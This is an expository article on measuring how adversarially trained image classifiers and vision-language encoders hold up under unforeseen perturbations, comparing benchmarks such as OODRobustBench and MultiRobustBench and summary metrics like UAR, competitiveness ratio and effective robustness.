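Two attacks are close if their strengths are close, and a stable model should have similar accuracy under both. The stability constant is the largest ratio of the change in accuracy to the change in strength, over all close pairs of a trained attack and a test attack. For example, if strength is measured by the best possible error, which is 30% under the trained attack and 32% under a warp, and a model's accuracy falls from 68% to 48%, the ratio is 20/2 = 10. A ratio of about 1 would mean that the model's accuracy fell only about as much as the best possible error rose.

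Nobody can search all possible models, so in practice researchers use the best adversarially trained model to estimate the minimum, and the estimate changes when training methods improve. Two perturbations can also be equally difficult without resembling each other. In the 2019 calibration, Gabor noise at size 400 and L∞ noise at 8/255 have nearly equal values, 66.2% and 66.9%, but look nothing alike.

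There is also a definition that depends on the model under test. In the 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues look at how far an attack can move the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to the classes. They prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is, with high probability, at most

M · average over images of (r₁ + r₂) + D

where r₁ and r₂ are the largest distances that the two attacks can move the logits, M reflects how quickly the loss changes with the logits, and D shrinks as the number of images grows. If neither attack moves the logits much, the two losses must be similar. The reverse doesn't hold, because the formula adds the distances instead of comparing them. Two identical attacks that each move the logits by 3 have a gap of zero, but the bound is 6M + D. The result can therefore show that two attacks are close for a given model but never that they are far apart.

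Of these definitions, similarity of construction is a reasonable basis for choosing the kinds of perturbation, with pixel or perceptual distance as a check. Difficulty is a better basis for setting their strength, because it distinguishes a model that fails to generalise from an attack that is harder for every model. If a model loses 20 points of accuracy under a warp that doesn't lower the accuracy of warp-trained models, the warp's difficulty can't explain the drop, however large the warp's pixel distance.

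## How much robust image classifiers lose on nearby perturbations

The loss depends mostly on the kind of perturbation. Image classifiers with L∞ adversarial training keep much of their robustness against somewhat larger L∞ noise or L2 noise, but they can lose most of it to small warps. The table shows a typical case from a 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues, using one of their models with ordinary L∞ adversarial training.

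| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 85.93% |
| L∞ attack, as in training | 51.44% |
| ReColor (colour changes) | 62.48% |
| L2 attack | 59.48% |
| StAdv (small warps) | 14.87% |
| All four attacks, counting only images that survive every one | 11.9% |

The model scores higher under ReColor and L2 because they are weaker attacks at these strengths, not because it is especially good at resisting them. An evaluator who added only those two would conclude that the model generalises very well, and one who added only StAdv would conclude the opposite.

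### Average losses across 706 models

Li and colleagues released OODRobustBench, the largest study of this kind, in 2023. They took 187 of its 706 models from RobustBench and other publications and trained the rest. They tested each model on six new attacks: one with a larger budget in the norm used to train it, one in the other norm, StAdv, ReColor, and two perceptual attacks called PPGD and LPA. For the Lp tests, they used an attack that is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack, and its scores differ from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

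The next table gives the mean loss in robust accuracy from changing the attack on the same images. The last column is for the model with the best original score in each group.

| Training | Models | New Lp attacks | Mean loss | Best model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 396 | L∞ 12/255, L2 0.5 | 18 points | 70.7% → 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 239 | L2 1, L∞ 8/255 | 42 points | 85.0% → 36.7% |
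| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 56 | L∞ 8/255, L2 1 | 22 points | 59.8% → 29.9% |

The L2 models face a harder test than the L∞ models on CIFAR-10, so the 42 points are not good evidence that L2 training generalises worst. The L2 models are tested at twice their training budget, and on L∞ perturbations that can be more than three times as long as that budget allows. The L∞ models on CIFAR-10 are tested at only one and a half times their budget, and on an L2 attack that is mild by comparison. The L2 models also start from higher scores, so they can drop further. On CIFAR-10, the best model of each kind ends up with nearly the same score.

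For an ordinary ResNet-18 with L∞ training on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report 49.4% accuracy under the original attack. Accuracy averages 45.5% under the two new Lp attacks, a loss of about 4 points, and 19.1% under the other four, a loss of about 30. Averaging over all six attacks gives a loss of about 21 points, which hides the split between Lp and other attacks that Dai and colleagues' table shows.

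More robust models lose more percentage points. The CIFAR-10 leader in L∞ loses 34.9, while a model trained with Wong, Rice and Kolter's fast method, ranked 111th on the original test, loses 18.5 (from 43.3% to 24.8%). Li and colleagues describe this pattern as diminishing returns. The two losses are closer as shares of the original score, at 49% and 43%. The leader still scores higher under the new attacks, but its lead shrinks from 27 points to 11.

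Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the original attack and changing the images. The mean losses were 18, 20 and 27 points in the same three groups, so for ImageNet models new images caused larger losses than new attacks. Part of the loss from new images is unrelated to attacks. The CIFAR-10 leader's accuracy without any attack falls from 93.2% to 76.0%, whereas changing the attack does not affect that accuracy.

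### How well the original score predicts the new one

A large loss may not matter to someone choosing between models if every model loses the same amount. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the original and new scores and computed R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. R² ranges from 0, when the original score is no help in predicting the new one, to 1, when it predicts the new one exactly.

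A model's original score predicts its accuracy under a different Lp attack with an R² above 0.7 in all three groups. The fit is closer when the new attack has a larger budget in the same norm than when it uses a different norm. For CIFAR-10 models with L∞ training, the original score also predicts accuracy under ReColor well, but it predicts accuracy under PPGD poorly, and R² is close to 0 for StAdv and LPA.

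The published L∞ ranking correlates strongly with performance on Lp noise of uncertain size, so it is a good guide to that kind of perturbation. It is almost useless for warps, which need a new test.

Rankings are also fairly stable at the top. Li and colleagues re-ranked models by averaging their scores on changed attacks and changed images. None of the original top ten for CIFAR-10 in L∞ moved more than four places. In their published lists, the largest moves were three places for CIFAR-10 in L2 and six for ImageNet.

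Models with nearly the same original score can differ widely under new attacks. HE (hypersphere embedding), a 2020 method, rose from 70th to 3rd. Its original score was 53.8%, and another model with the same architecture scored 53.5%. Under the six new attacks, HE scored 46.2% and the other model 27.8%. Dai and colleagues' 2025 results contain a similar pair, with L∞ accuracies of 51.44% and 51.49%. Under StAdv, the first model scores 14.87% and the second, which was trained with an extra loss term, scores 34.78%.

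HE's 18-point advantage needs another check before anyone relies on it. The method rescales a network's features and weights, and unusual scaling of the output scores can weaken some attacks. Li and colleagues compared their Lp attack with AutoAttack, but they took the settings for the four other attacks from earlier work, so the results from those four could overstate HE's robustness. The same doubt applies to the first-place model, which combines two networks and scores 46.7% under the new attacks.

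#### The correlations depend on which models are in the sample

Li and colleagues found that R² changed when they removed the weaker models, many of which they had trained themselves. For CIFAR-10 models trained with L∞ perturbations, R² fell for ReColor and for the switch to L2, which they attribute to the greater variety of training methods among the public models. For models trained with L2 perturbations, most correlations became stronger, because the public models and the researchers' own models had followed different linear trends.

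R² also depends on how widely the models' scores vary. Suppose models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the line's predictions for them have a standard deviation of 6. Then R² is 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9. For a group of similar models whose predictions have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same scatter gives 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Most buyers are choosing within such a narrow group, so a correlation across hundreds of good and bad models overstates how useful the original score is to them.

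Li and colleagues extended the lines to estimate that a model with perfect robustness to its trained perturbations would average 52% under the new attacks on CIFAR-10 if it trained in L∞, and 35% if it trained in L2. The estimate for ImageNet is 52%. These are long extrapolations because no model is close to a perfect original score, and they assume that developers keep using the same kinds of training. HE and the two-network model come within six points of the 52% estimate for CIFAR-10 with original scores of only 53.8% and 69.5%. If these two models' results hold up under stronger attacks, the estimated limit applies only to models trained in the usual ways.

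### Larger training budgets

In 2019, Kang and colleagues tested whether training on stronger perturbations also protects against nearby ones, as part of a study of 48 adversarially trained models and eight attacks on ImageNet-100. All the models used the ResNet-50 architecture. The last three columns below show scores rather than accuracies. Each score combines results at six strengths of an attack, on a scale where 100 would match models trained on that attack.

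| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
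| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training on stronger L∞ perturbations, up to 4/255, improves robustness to both L∞ and unforeseen attacks. Between 4/255 and 8/255, the L∞ score rises by more than ten points while the score on unforeseen attacks stays the same. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the L∞ score rises from 82.6 to 89.1, but the score on unforeseen attacks falls from 42.2 to 37.5. Choosing a model by L∞ score alone would therefore favor the 16/255 model, which is less robust to unforeseen attacks than the 4/255 model.

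Part of the rise in the L∞ column comes from testing every model at the same six L∞ strengths, which run from 1/255 to 32/255. Two of these strengths exceed the training budget of a model trained at 8/255, but only one exceeds that of a model trained at 16/255.

The fall on unforeseen attacks is unlikely to simply reflect the drop of about five points in clean accuracy at the same step. The L2 model in the table has lower clean accuracy than the L∞ model trained at 8/255 but scores 8.5 points higher on unforeseen attacks. Doubling the L2 model's budget lowers its clean accuracy to 68.3%, below that of every L∞ model, but it still scores 50.5 on unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong L∞ training fits L∞ perturbations at the expense of others.

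Even the worst adversarially trained model in the table scores more than twice as high on unforeseen attacks as the ordinary model, so some of the robustness from L∞ training carries over. These scores are still lower than the scores above 80 that training on each attack itself could achieve.

The study has limits. The attacks pushed each image towards a wrong class chosen at random, which is harder than causing any error, so the underlying accuracies are higher than they would be in a standard test. The evidence for the decline at 16/255 also comes from a single architecture and 100 classes. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues used the full ImageNet and a different mix of attacks, and found that accuracy on unforeseen attacks rose from 6.4% to 7.9% to 10.0% as they raised the L∞ training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. They didn't report a model trained at 16/255, so the two studies don't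 contradict each other. Neither gives a reason to worry about the usual ImageNet training budget of 4/255.

### Unforeseen attacks on undefended models

Kaufmann and colleagues' 2023 study includes many models without adversarial training. Its main score is the average accuracy under eight unforeseen attacks at medium strength. The L∞ column below comes from PGD at 4/255, and the last column is computed from the published accuracies for each attack.

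| Model | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | Mean of eight attacks | JPEG attack | Mean without JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 10.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 20.0% |
| ViT-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 22.0% |
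| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| DINOv2 (large), no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 29.6% |

The accuracy of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 drops from 38.9% to 10.0%. The 38.9% was measured at 4/255, half the model's training budget. At the full 8/255, its accuracy would be lower, so the drop to 10.0% would be smaller.

ConvNeXt-V2-large has no L∞ robustness but scores nearly twice as high on unforeseen attacks as this L∞-trained ResNet-50. The two models also differ in architecture, size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Within one architecture, adversarial training helps a lot. It raises the ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to 10.0%. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base scores 22.3%, compared with 9.7% for an undefended first-generation ConvNeXt of the same size (89 million weights).

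Adversarial training helps more against some of the eight attacks than others. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base and ViT-base do far better than the undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large on JPEG and snow, and better on wood rings. ConvNeXt-V2-large does better on warps, coloured polygons, pixelation, glitches and striped noise. Without JPEG, its average is slightly above that of the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base, so which kind of model looks more robust depends on which attacks the benchmark includes.

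#### Is L2 training better than L∞ training?

Both versions of ImageNet-UA recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training. In the 2023 results for ResNet-50, L2 training's whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Without it, the L∞ model scores 10.4% and the L2 model 10.2%. The L∞ model's 6.9% on JPEG looks unusually low, since the other two L∞-trained networks score 39.0% and 52.6%.

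The 2019 evidence is broader, with L2 training substantially improving the scores against every unforeseen attack except fog. But the L2 budget was large, at 9.4. That is about three quarters of the L2 norm of a full L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, which is about 12.2. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is much smaller by this measure, and the advantage may not carry over to it. In Kaufmann and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, models trained with a great deal of generated data scored almost the same on unforeseen attacks, 51.2% when trained at 0.5 in L2 and 51.5% when trained at 4/255 in L∞.

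#### Conflicting figures for DINOv2

Kaufmann and colleagues' paper has two summary tables that disagree on DINOv2. One gives 27.7% accuracy under L∞ attack and 27.2% on unforeseen attacks. The other gives 15.3% and 27.7%. The second is more credible. Its accuracies for the eight attacks do average 27.7%, and 15.3% at 4/255 fits between the same paper's PGD results at 2/255 and 8/255. The first table may have put the score for unforeseen attacks in the L∞ column. (The tables also disagree on whether the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base had a training budget of 4/255 or 8/255.)

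Both L∞ figures overstate DINOv2's true robustness, which is close to zero under stronger attacks. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), for example, reports 1.8% under AutoAttack. DINOv2 is therefore another model with practically no L∞ robustness and a high score on unforeseen attacks, though that score also comes from PGD and could fall under a better search method.

#### Common corruptions are a different test again

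A model that does well on common corruptions can still do badly on these tests. DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest ImageNet-C error of any training method in Mintun and colleagues' comparison. But a ResNet-50 trained this way gets only 1.8% accuracy on the eight unforeseen attacks, compared with 1.0% for ordinary training in the same set of results. Kaufmann and colleagues found that ImageNet-C scores track accuracy under the random versions of their attacks. Once the distortions are optimised, the pattern across models looks more like the one for Lp attacks.

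### The worst of 180 attacks

Averages over attacks are useful to someone who expects a mixture of distortions, but an attacker who can choose will pick whichever attack works best. For their 2023 benchmark MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. The types are three Lp-norm attacks, StAdv, ReColor, Elastic, two JPEG attacks and a perceptual attack. They scored each model's accuracy on an attack as a percentage of the accuracy a ResNet-18 reaches after training on that attack.

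The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score, which counts only the attack that hurts a model most, was 3.30. Scores are relative to the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the attack, which can't exceed 100%, so even the best model classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. Under their worst attacks, all 16 models did worse than random guessing, which would get 10% right.

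The comparison with guessing is less alarming than it sounds. A program that guesses without using the picture gets 10% accuracy under any attack, because no perturbation can influence it. The accuracy of a model that uses the picture will eventually fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows, and MultiRobustBench uses budgets up to about 0.1 in L∞ and 2.5 in L2, roughly three and five times the usual training budgets. The largest L∞ budget, about 25/255, is enough to fool people on CIFAR-10. The worst case over all 180 attacks therefore partly reflects perturbations that are no longer nearby or no longer preserve the correct label.

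Elastic and StAdv, the two attacks that move pixels, were generally the hardest. The best score any model reached was 38.48 on Elastic and 50.35 on StAdv. These scores are averages over attack strengths, so they don't depend on the most extreme setting alone. They also agree with the low StAdv accuracy in Dai and colleagues' later work.

Training on more kinds of attack helped surprisingly little. The model with the highest average score was trained on L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations together. The second-best model, which scored 65.44, was trained only on L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, with a million generated images added to its data. Both are wide networks with extra training data, while the reference models are small ResNet-18s without it, so the top two scores partly reflect larger networks and more data as well as how well the models' robustness carries over.

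The average and worst-case scores can also move in opposite directions. When Dai and colleagues tracked models during training on perceptual attacks, the average score generally rose with each pass through the data, while the worst-case score fell. They traced the fall to Elastic, an attack that warps the image, and found that the worst-case score on the other attack types improved. A developer who watched only the average would have kept training while the models became more vulnerable to warps.

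### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The pattern is probably still true of current image classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 model on the L∞ leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, only three points above the best model in OODRobustBench. Li and colleagues' results imply that models gain a little less than half a point under the six new attacks for each extra point on the original test. Based on those earlier models, I would forecast a gain of about one and a half points for the current best model. The direct evidence from 2025 is Dai and colleagues' model, which has a robust accuracy of 51.44% in L∞ and 14.87% under StAdv and fits the older results closely.

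Testing a model with a newer attack doesn't always test it on new perturbations. *Robustness Tokens* adds a few learned inputs to DINOv2 and trains them against PGD. Under AutoAttack, the large model's accuracy is 60.1% with the tokens and 1.8% without, which the paper presents as generalisation to a different attack. But AutoAttack is mainly a better way to search a given set of perturbations, so it would test generalisation only if the norm or budget had also changed. The attack also seems to have targeted the original DINOv2, without the tokens. If so, the 60.1% was measured on images made to fool a different model, and attacking the model with the tokens could lower it a great deal.

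For vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures or describe them, recent tests have mostly used larger L∞ budgets. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) tested versions of LLaVA, an open model that uses CLIP to process the picture, with attacks meant to make the model produce a chosen output. At 4/255, every version with an adversarially trained image encoder resisted, and only the version with the original CLIP failed. At 16/255, the robust versions differed, and one of the paper's own models did best, so a test at 4/255 alone would have missed these differences. Resisting this kind of attack is a modest achievement, since a model can avoid the attacker's chosen output and still describe the picture wrongly.

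*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) measured output quality at a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is larger than in its main experiments. LLaVA with the original CLIP failed almost completely, while versions with adversarially trained encoders kept some of their performance. On CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match ones written by people, the paper's own method, DAFT, beat the FARE encoder by 1.8 points and TeCoA by 8.0. On question answering, it beat FARE by 1.4 points and TeCoA by 0.6. FARE was therefore about six points ahead of TeCoA on captions but slightly behind it on questions. An evaluator of image classifiers has to vary only the perturbation, but for these models the task can also change the ranking.

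These results show that adversarial training of the image encoder still helps at larger L∞ budgets, but they don't show whether vision-language models share the classifiers' weakness to warps. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) hints that they might. It found that vision-language models are highly sensitive to spatial distortions and to resampling, which changes an image's resolution. However, it used ordinary corruptions rather than distortions optimised to cause errors, so the result can't be compared directly with StAdv or Elastic. A direct test would run a warping attack on LLaVA with the FARE and TeCoA encoders and compare the drop in performance with the drop under L∞ noise.

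## Summarising the results without hiding the failure

A model trained against L∞ perturbations of 8/255 will almost always score lower at 12/255. Part of that fall occurs because the larger budget makes the test harder for any model, including one trained at 12/255, and not because the model generalises poorly. Kang and colleagues measured this effect when they calibrated their attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy among their L∞-trained models was 71.3% at 8/255 and 46.5% at 16/255. Doubling the budget lowered the best accuracy by about 25 points, even though they could pick the most suitable model for each test.

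### Subtracting the price of a stronger attack

Let P stand for one type of attack at one strength. Write acc(h, P) for the robust accuracy of model h under P, and acc\*(P) for the best accuracy any model can reach under P. As before, the accuracy of a reference model trained on P itself stands in for acc\*(P). For the original attack P₁ and a nearby attack P₂,

excess loss = [acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)] − [acc\*(P₁) − acc\*(P₂)]

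The first bracket is the measured fall. The second is the fall that the stronger attack would cause even in a model trained on it. Suppose a model scores 50% at 8/255 and 32% at 12/255, while the reference models score 52% and 40%. The model falls by 18 points and the reference models by 12, so only 6 points are evidence of poor generalisation. Li and colleagues report average losses for OODRobustBench without this correction, so those losses include the fall expected from the stronger attack.

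The score depends on the choice of reference. Kang and colleagues fix one architecture per dataset and recommend using their published values for other architectures too, which keeps scores from different groups comparable. Dai and colleagues' 2023 benchmark trains three ResNet-18 models on each attack and averages the results. It keeps the version from each training run that was most robust on the test set, which makes the references look slightly better than they are. Someone judging a single model should preferably train references with the same architecture and data, so that model size doesn't inflate the score.

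### Plain and normalised averages

The simplest summary is UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), from Kaufmann and colleagues:

UA2 = average over the eight core attacks P of acc(h, P)

Each attack is run at one fixed strength, and the scores are averaged. The average is easy to understand, but it gives a point gained under an easy attack the same weight as one gained under a very hard attack. It can also hide a near-total failure. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base averages 22.3% but scores only 2.5% under Kaleidoscope, compared with 47.9% under Wood.

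UAR (Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness), the score from the 2019 version, corrects for difficulty. For one type of attack at six sizes P₁ to P₆,

UAR = 100 × [sum of acc(h, Pₖ)] / [sum of acc\*(Pₖ)]

mUAR is the mean UAR over the six attacks that developers were not supposed to train on. A UAR of 100 means that the model's accuracies have the same sum as those of the reference models.

A model can have a high UAR even if it fails completely at the larger sizes, because UAR adds the accuracies before dividing, so the small sizes, where accuracies are high, dominate the result. For L∞ on ImageNet-100, the six reference accuracies add up to 362.8, and the largest size, 32/255, contributes only 12.9. A model that matched the references everywhere else but got every image wrong at 32/255 would still have a UAR of 96.4. If it also got every image wrong at 16/255, its UAR would be 85.4.

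The competitiveness ratio (CR) of Dai and colleagues divides first and averages afterwards:

average CR = 100 × average over P of [acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)]

Every attack now has the same weight, however hard it is. This makes a collapse under a strong attack more visible, but it also makes the score unstable when a reference accuracy is close to zero. At the largest JPEG size on ImageNet-100, the best model in the 2019 calibration reached only 1.1% accuracy. Improving from 0% to 1.1% there would raise a model's average ratio over the six JPEG sizes by 16.7 points, but its UAR by only 0.3 points.

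Dai and colleagues also tried dividing the average accuracy by the average reference accuracy. For a single type of attack, this is the same as UAR. It raised all the scores but left the top three models in the same order.

### Worst cases and sudden drops

For attackers who can choose their attack, Dai and colleagues also report the lowest ratio:

worst-case CR = 100 × minimum over P of [acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)]

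Dividing by the reference accuracy allows for how hard each attack is, unlike simply counting the images a model classifies correctly under every attack. If the test includes an attack under which even the best model does no better than guessing, that count will be low for every model.

The stability constant, introduced earlier as a way of defining "nearby", is meant to detect sudden drops:

SC = maximum over P₁ and P₂ of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

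P₁ is an attack used in training, P₂ is any other attack in the test, and s is an attack's strength, measured by the reference model's error. The comparison includes only pairs whose strengths differ by at most 3 points. The attacks used in training include those at every tested budget up to the training budget, and "no attack".

The published constants, which range from 1.75 to 5,823, are hard to interpret. A model would get 5,823 if, for example, its accuracy differed by 58.23 points between two attacks whose strengths differed by 0.01 points. If the large values arise this way, the constant depends mostly on how close the two attacks' reference accuracies are. This would also explain why nearly all the constants stayed the same when Dai and colleagues narrowed the limit from 3 points to 1.

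The constant of 1.75 belongs to a model trained without any adversarial examples. The formula treats clean inputs as this model's only training attack, so it compares the model's clean accuracy with its accuracy under very weak attacks and leaves out the other attacks. The model's worst-case CR is 2.47, which does not indicate a stable model. Dai and colleagues advise comparing constants only between models trained on the same attacks.

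### Distance above the trend

Another approach compares a model with other models instead of with the best achievable accuracy. Li and colleagues define adversarial effective robustness (AER) as

AER(h) = R_new(h) − β(R_orig(h))

where R_orig is the original robust accuracy, R_new is the robust accuracy after the shift, and β is a straight line fitted to the two scores of many models. A positive value means that the model does better after the shift than its original score would suggest.

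Li and colleagues adapted the idea from effective robustness, which does the same for ordinary accuracy. They fit their line to the raw accuracies. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) first convert each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), because the points then lie closer to a straight line. The two methods can give different predictions, especially near 0% and 100%, so a report should state which it uses.

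A model can have a high AER and still have low robustness. One of the models in OODRobustBench, trained against colour changes, has 3.4% robust accuracy on shifted images. Its AER is +2.6 because its original robust accuracy was just 8.5%. An ordinary L∞-trained model has 30.2% robust accuracy on the same images but an AER of only +0.2. Li and colleagues leave the AER blank for models whose robustness is practically zero, but this colour-trained model was just robust enough to be given one.

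Effective robustness can fall while a model improves. Andreassen and colleagues tracked pretrained models during fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Effective robustness peaked partway through and then declined, while accuracy on both the original and the shifted images was still rising. Using effective robustness to decide when to stop training would therefore have produced a model less accurate on both.

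### Averaging over a range of budgets

A standard evaluation gives accuracy at zero and at the target budget, with nothing in between. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, propose to average over the whole range:

expected robustness = (1/ε_g) · ∫ acc(h, ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_g

Here ε_g is the target budget and acc(h, ε) is the robust accuracy at budget ε. The integral is the area under the accuracy curve, which is estimated by joining the measured points with straight lines. The score assumes that every budget up to the target is equally likely, though the attacker still picks the most harmful perturbation at each budget. An evaluator who knows more about the attackers can weight the budgets differently. Putting all the weight on ε_g gives the usual robust accuracy.

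The extra information can change which model looks best. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin transformer to recognise dog breeds, once with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255 and once with a budget that rose from zero to 4/255. The fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy at 4/255, 26.9% against 24.3%. But the rising budget gave higher clean accuracy, 72.7% against 61.9%, and higher expected robustness, 48.5% against 44.2%. Which model is better depends on how often real attackers would use the full budget.

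The score does not cover nearby perturbations beyond the target because its range stops there. The same calculation can include them if the range runs from the training budget to a larger one.

### Two models with the same average

The following numbers are invented. Models A and B were both trained against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and they have the same accuracy at every budget up to that limit. The four new tests use two larger budgets and two sizes of an attack that changes colours. Each reference accuracy comes from a model trained on the attack in its row.

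| Attack | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| L∞, 8/255 (training budget) | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| L∞, 9/255 (new) | 49% | 47% | 30% |
| L∞, 12/255 (new) | 40% | 38% | 10% |
| Small colour change (new) | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Large colour change (new) | 64% | 35% | 62% |

Beyond the training budget, Model A declines gradually and stays 2 points below the reference at both new L∞ budgets. Model B loses 20 points between 8/255 and 9/255 and another 20 by 12/255. Its much better results on colour changes offset these losses, so both models average 45% on the new tests.

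For AER, suppose that lines fitted to other models predict that a model that scores 50% at 8/255 will average 40% on the new tests and score 36% on the 12/255 test alone. UAR here uses two sizes per attack instead of six, and both forms of CR use the four new tests.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, as in UA2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Excess loss, 8/255 to 12/255 | 0 | 28 |
| UAR, L∞ | 95.5 | 44.9 |
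| UAR, colour changes | 66.0 | 97.2 |
| Mean UAR | 80.7 | 71.1 |
| Average CR | 80.2 | 70.1 |
| Worst-case CR | 54.7 | 25.0 |
| Stability constant | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| AER, average of the new tests | +5 | +5 |
| AER, 12/255 only | +2 | −26 |
| Expected robustness, 0 to 8/255 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| The same average, 8/255 to 12/255 | 44.0 | 25.0 |

Three of the scores are identical for the two models: the plain average, the AER based on it, and expected robustness up to the training budget. AER could not have helped here because the line predicts the same new score for any two models with the same original score, so any difference in their AER is just the difference in their new scores.

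A scores about ten points higher than B on both mean UAR and average CR, partly because the reference accuracies happen to be lower for the L∞ tests than for the colour tests. Each point of accuracy on the L∞ tests therefore raises the score more. If the colour attack had been the harder one, the same formulas could have put B ahead. A reader who sees only the scores of 80 and 70 would probably conclude that B is slightly weaker and miss that it stops working just past its training budget.

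The excess loss, the separate UAR for L∞, the AER at 12/255 and the average from 8/255 to 12/255 all show the collapse clearly because each measures larger L∞ budgets alone. The worst-case CR also separates the models, but it doesn't show that the attack responsible is the large colour change for A and L∞ at 12/255 for B.

The stability constant works well here only because a single pair of attacks, 8/255 and 9/255, is close enough in strength to count. If the reference accuracy for the large colour change were 51.9% instead of 64%, that attack would differ from the trained one by 0.1 points. A's accuracy changes by 15 points between the two attacks and B's by 12, so the constants would become 150 for A and 120 for B, and A would look less stable. B would get 120 even though its accuracy rose on the new attack, because the formula ignores the direction of the change.

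B is still the better choice for a buyer who expects colour changes and is sure that no attacker will exceed 8/255.

### How the choice of tests and references changes the scores

Averages depend on which attacks are in the test. If the evaluator leaves out the small colour change, A averages 40% and B averages 34%. If the evaluator leaves out L∞ at 9/255 instead, A averages 44.3% and B averages 50%. Both sets of three tests look reasonable, so the evaluator has to choose the attacks before seeing the results.

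A worst-case score avoids this kind of balancing, but it depends on a single attack. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on perceptual attacks with and without a million generated images. When they computed the worst case separately for each of nine attack types, the extra data had helped on six and done considerable harm on two, StAdv and ReColor. The overall worst-case CR was about the same with and without the extra data because it came from Elastic, the hardest attack for these models. The choice of the strongest setting also matters, because if every model fails at that setting, the worst case can't separate good models from bad ones.

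Normalised scores are reliable only if the reference models are well trained. Suppose the reference for 12/255 in the invented example had been badly trained and reached 25% instead of 40%. The drop attributed to the stronger attack would rise from 12 points to 27, and B's excess loss would fall from 28 points to 13. B's ratio at 12/255 would rise from 25 to 40, so a weak reference makes a poor model look better. A's ratio would be 152, and a value so far above 100 is a sign that the reference is too weak, or that the tested model is much larger or had more training data. References for new types of attack are the most likely to be weak, because fewer people have worked on training against those attacks.

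AER similarly depends on the other models in the comparison. As Li and colleagues found for L2 training, public models and the researchers' own models can follow different lines, and a line through both groups describes neither very well. If better training methods become common, the line moves up and an unchanged model's AER goes down. Without a list of the models used to fit the line, readers therefore can't compare an AER with one from another study.

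### Curves, tables and confidence intervals

Each of these scores can hide a collapse, so the evaluator should publish the accuracies it is computed from. For each type of attack, the evaluator should plot robust accuracy against attack strength, from zero strength to well beyond the training budget, with the reference accuracies on the same chart. Model B's problem is obvious on such a curve. A table with one row per attack shows failures on particular types. For every model on its leaderboard, the MultiRobustBench website gives the accuracy at each strength and a separate CR for each type of attack.

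A full curve doesn't have to take much more computation than a few points. Dai and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest tested strength at which each image fails. With 20 strengths, this takes about five attacks per image instead of 20, and adding up the results gives the whole curve. The shortcut assumes that an image that fails at one strength also fails at every larger one. The resulting curve can therefore never rise, which hides the sign of a faulty attack described earlier, so it is worth also running the attack separately at a few strengths to check that accuracy doesn't increase with strength.

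Each accuracy also needs a confidence interval. Andreassen and colleagues plot 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy of 38% has an interval of about 35% to 41%. The exact method matters most near zero, where the usual approximation is unreliable. If a model gets none of the 1,000 images right, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, while the exact interval runs from 0% to about 0.4%.

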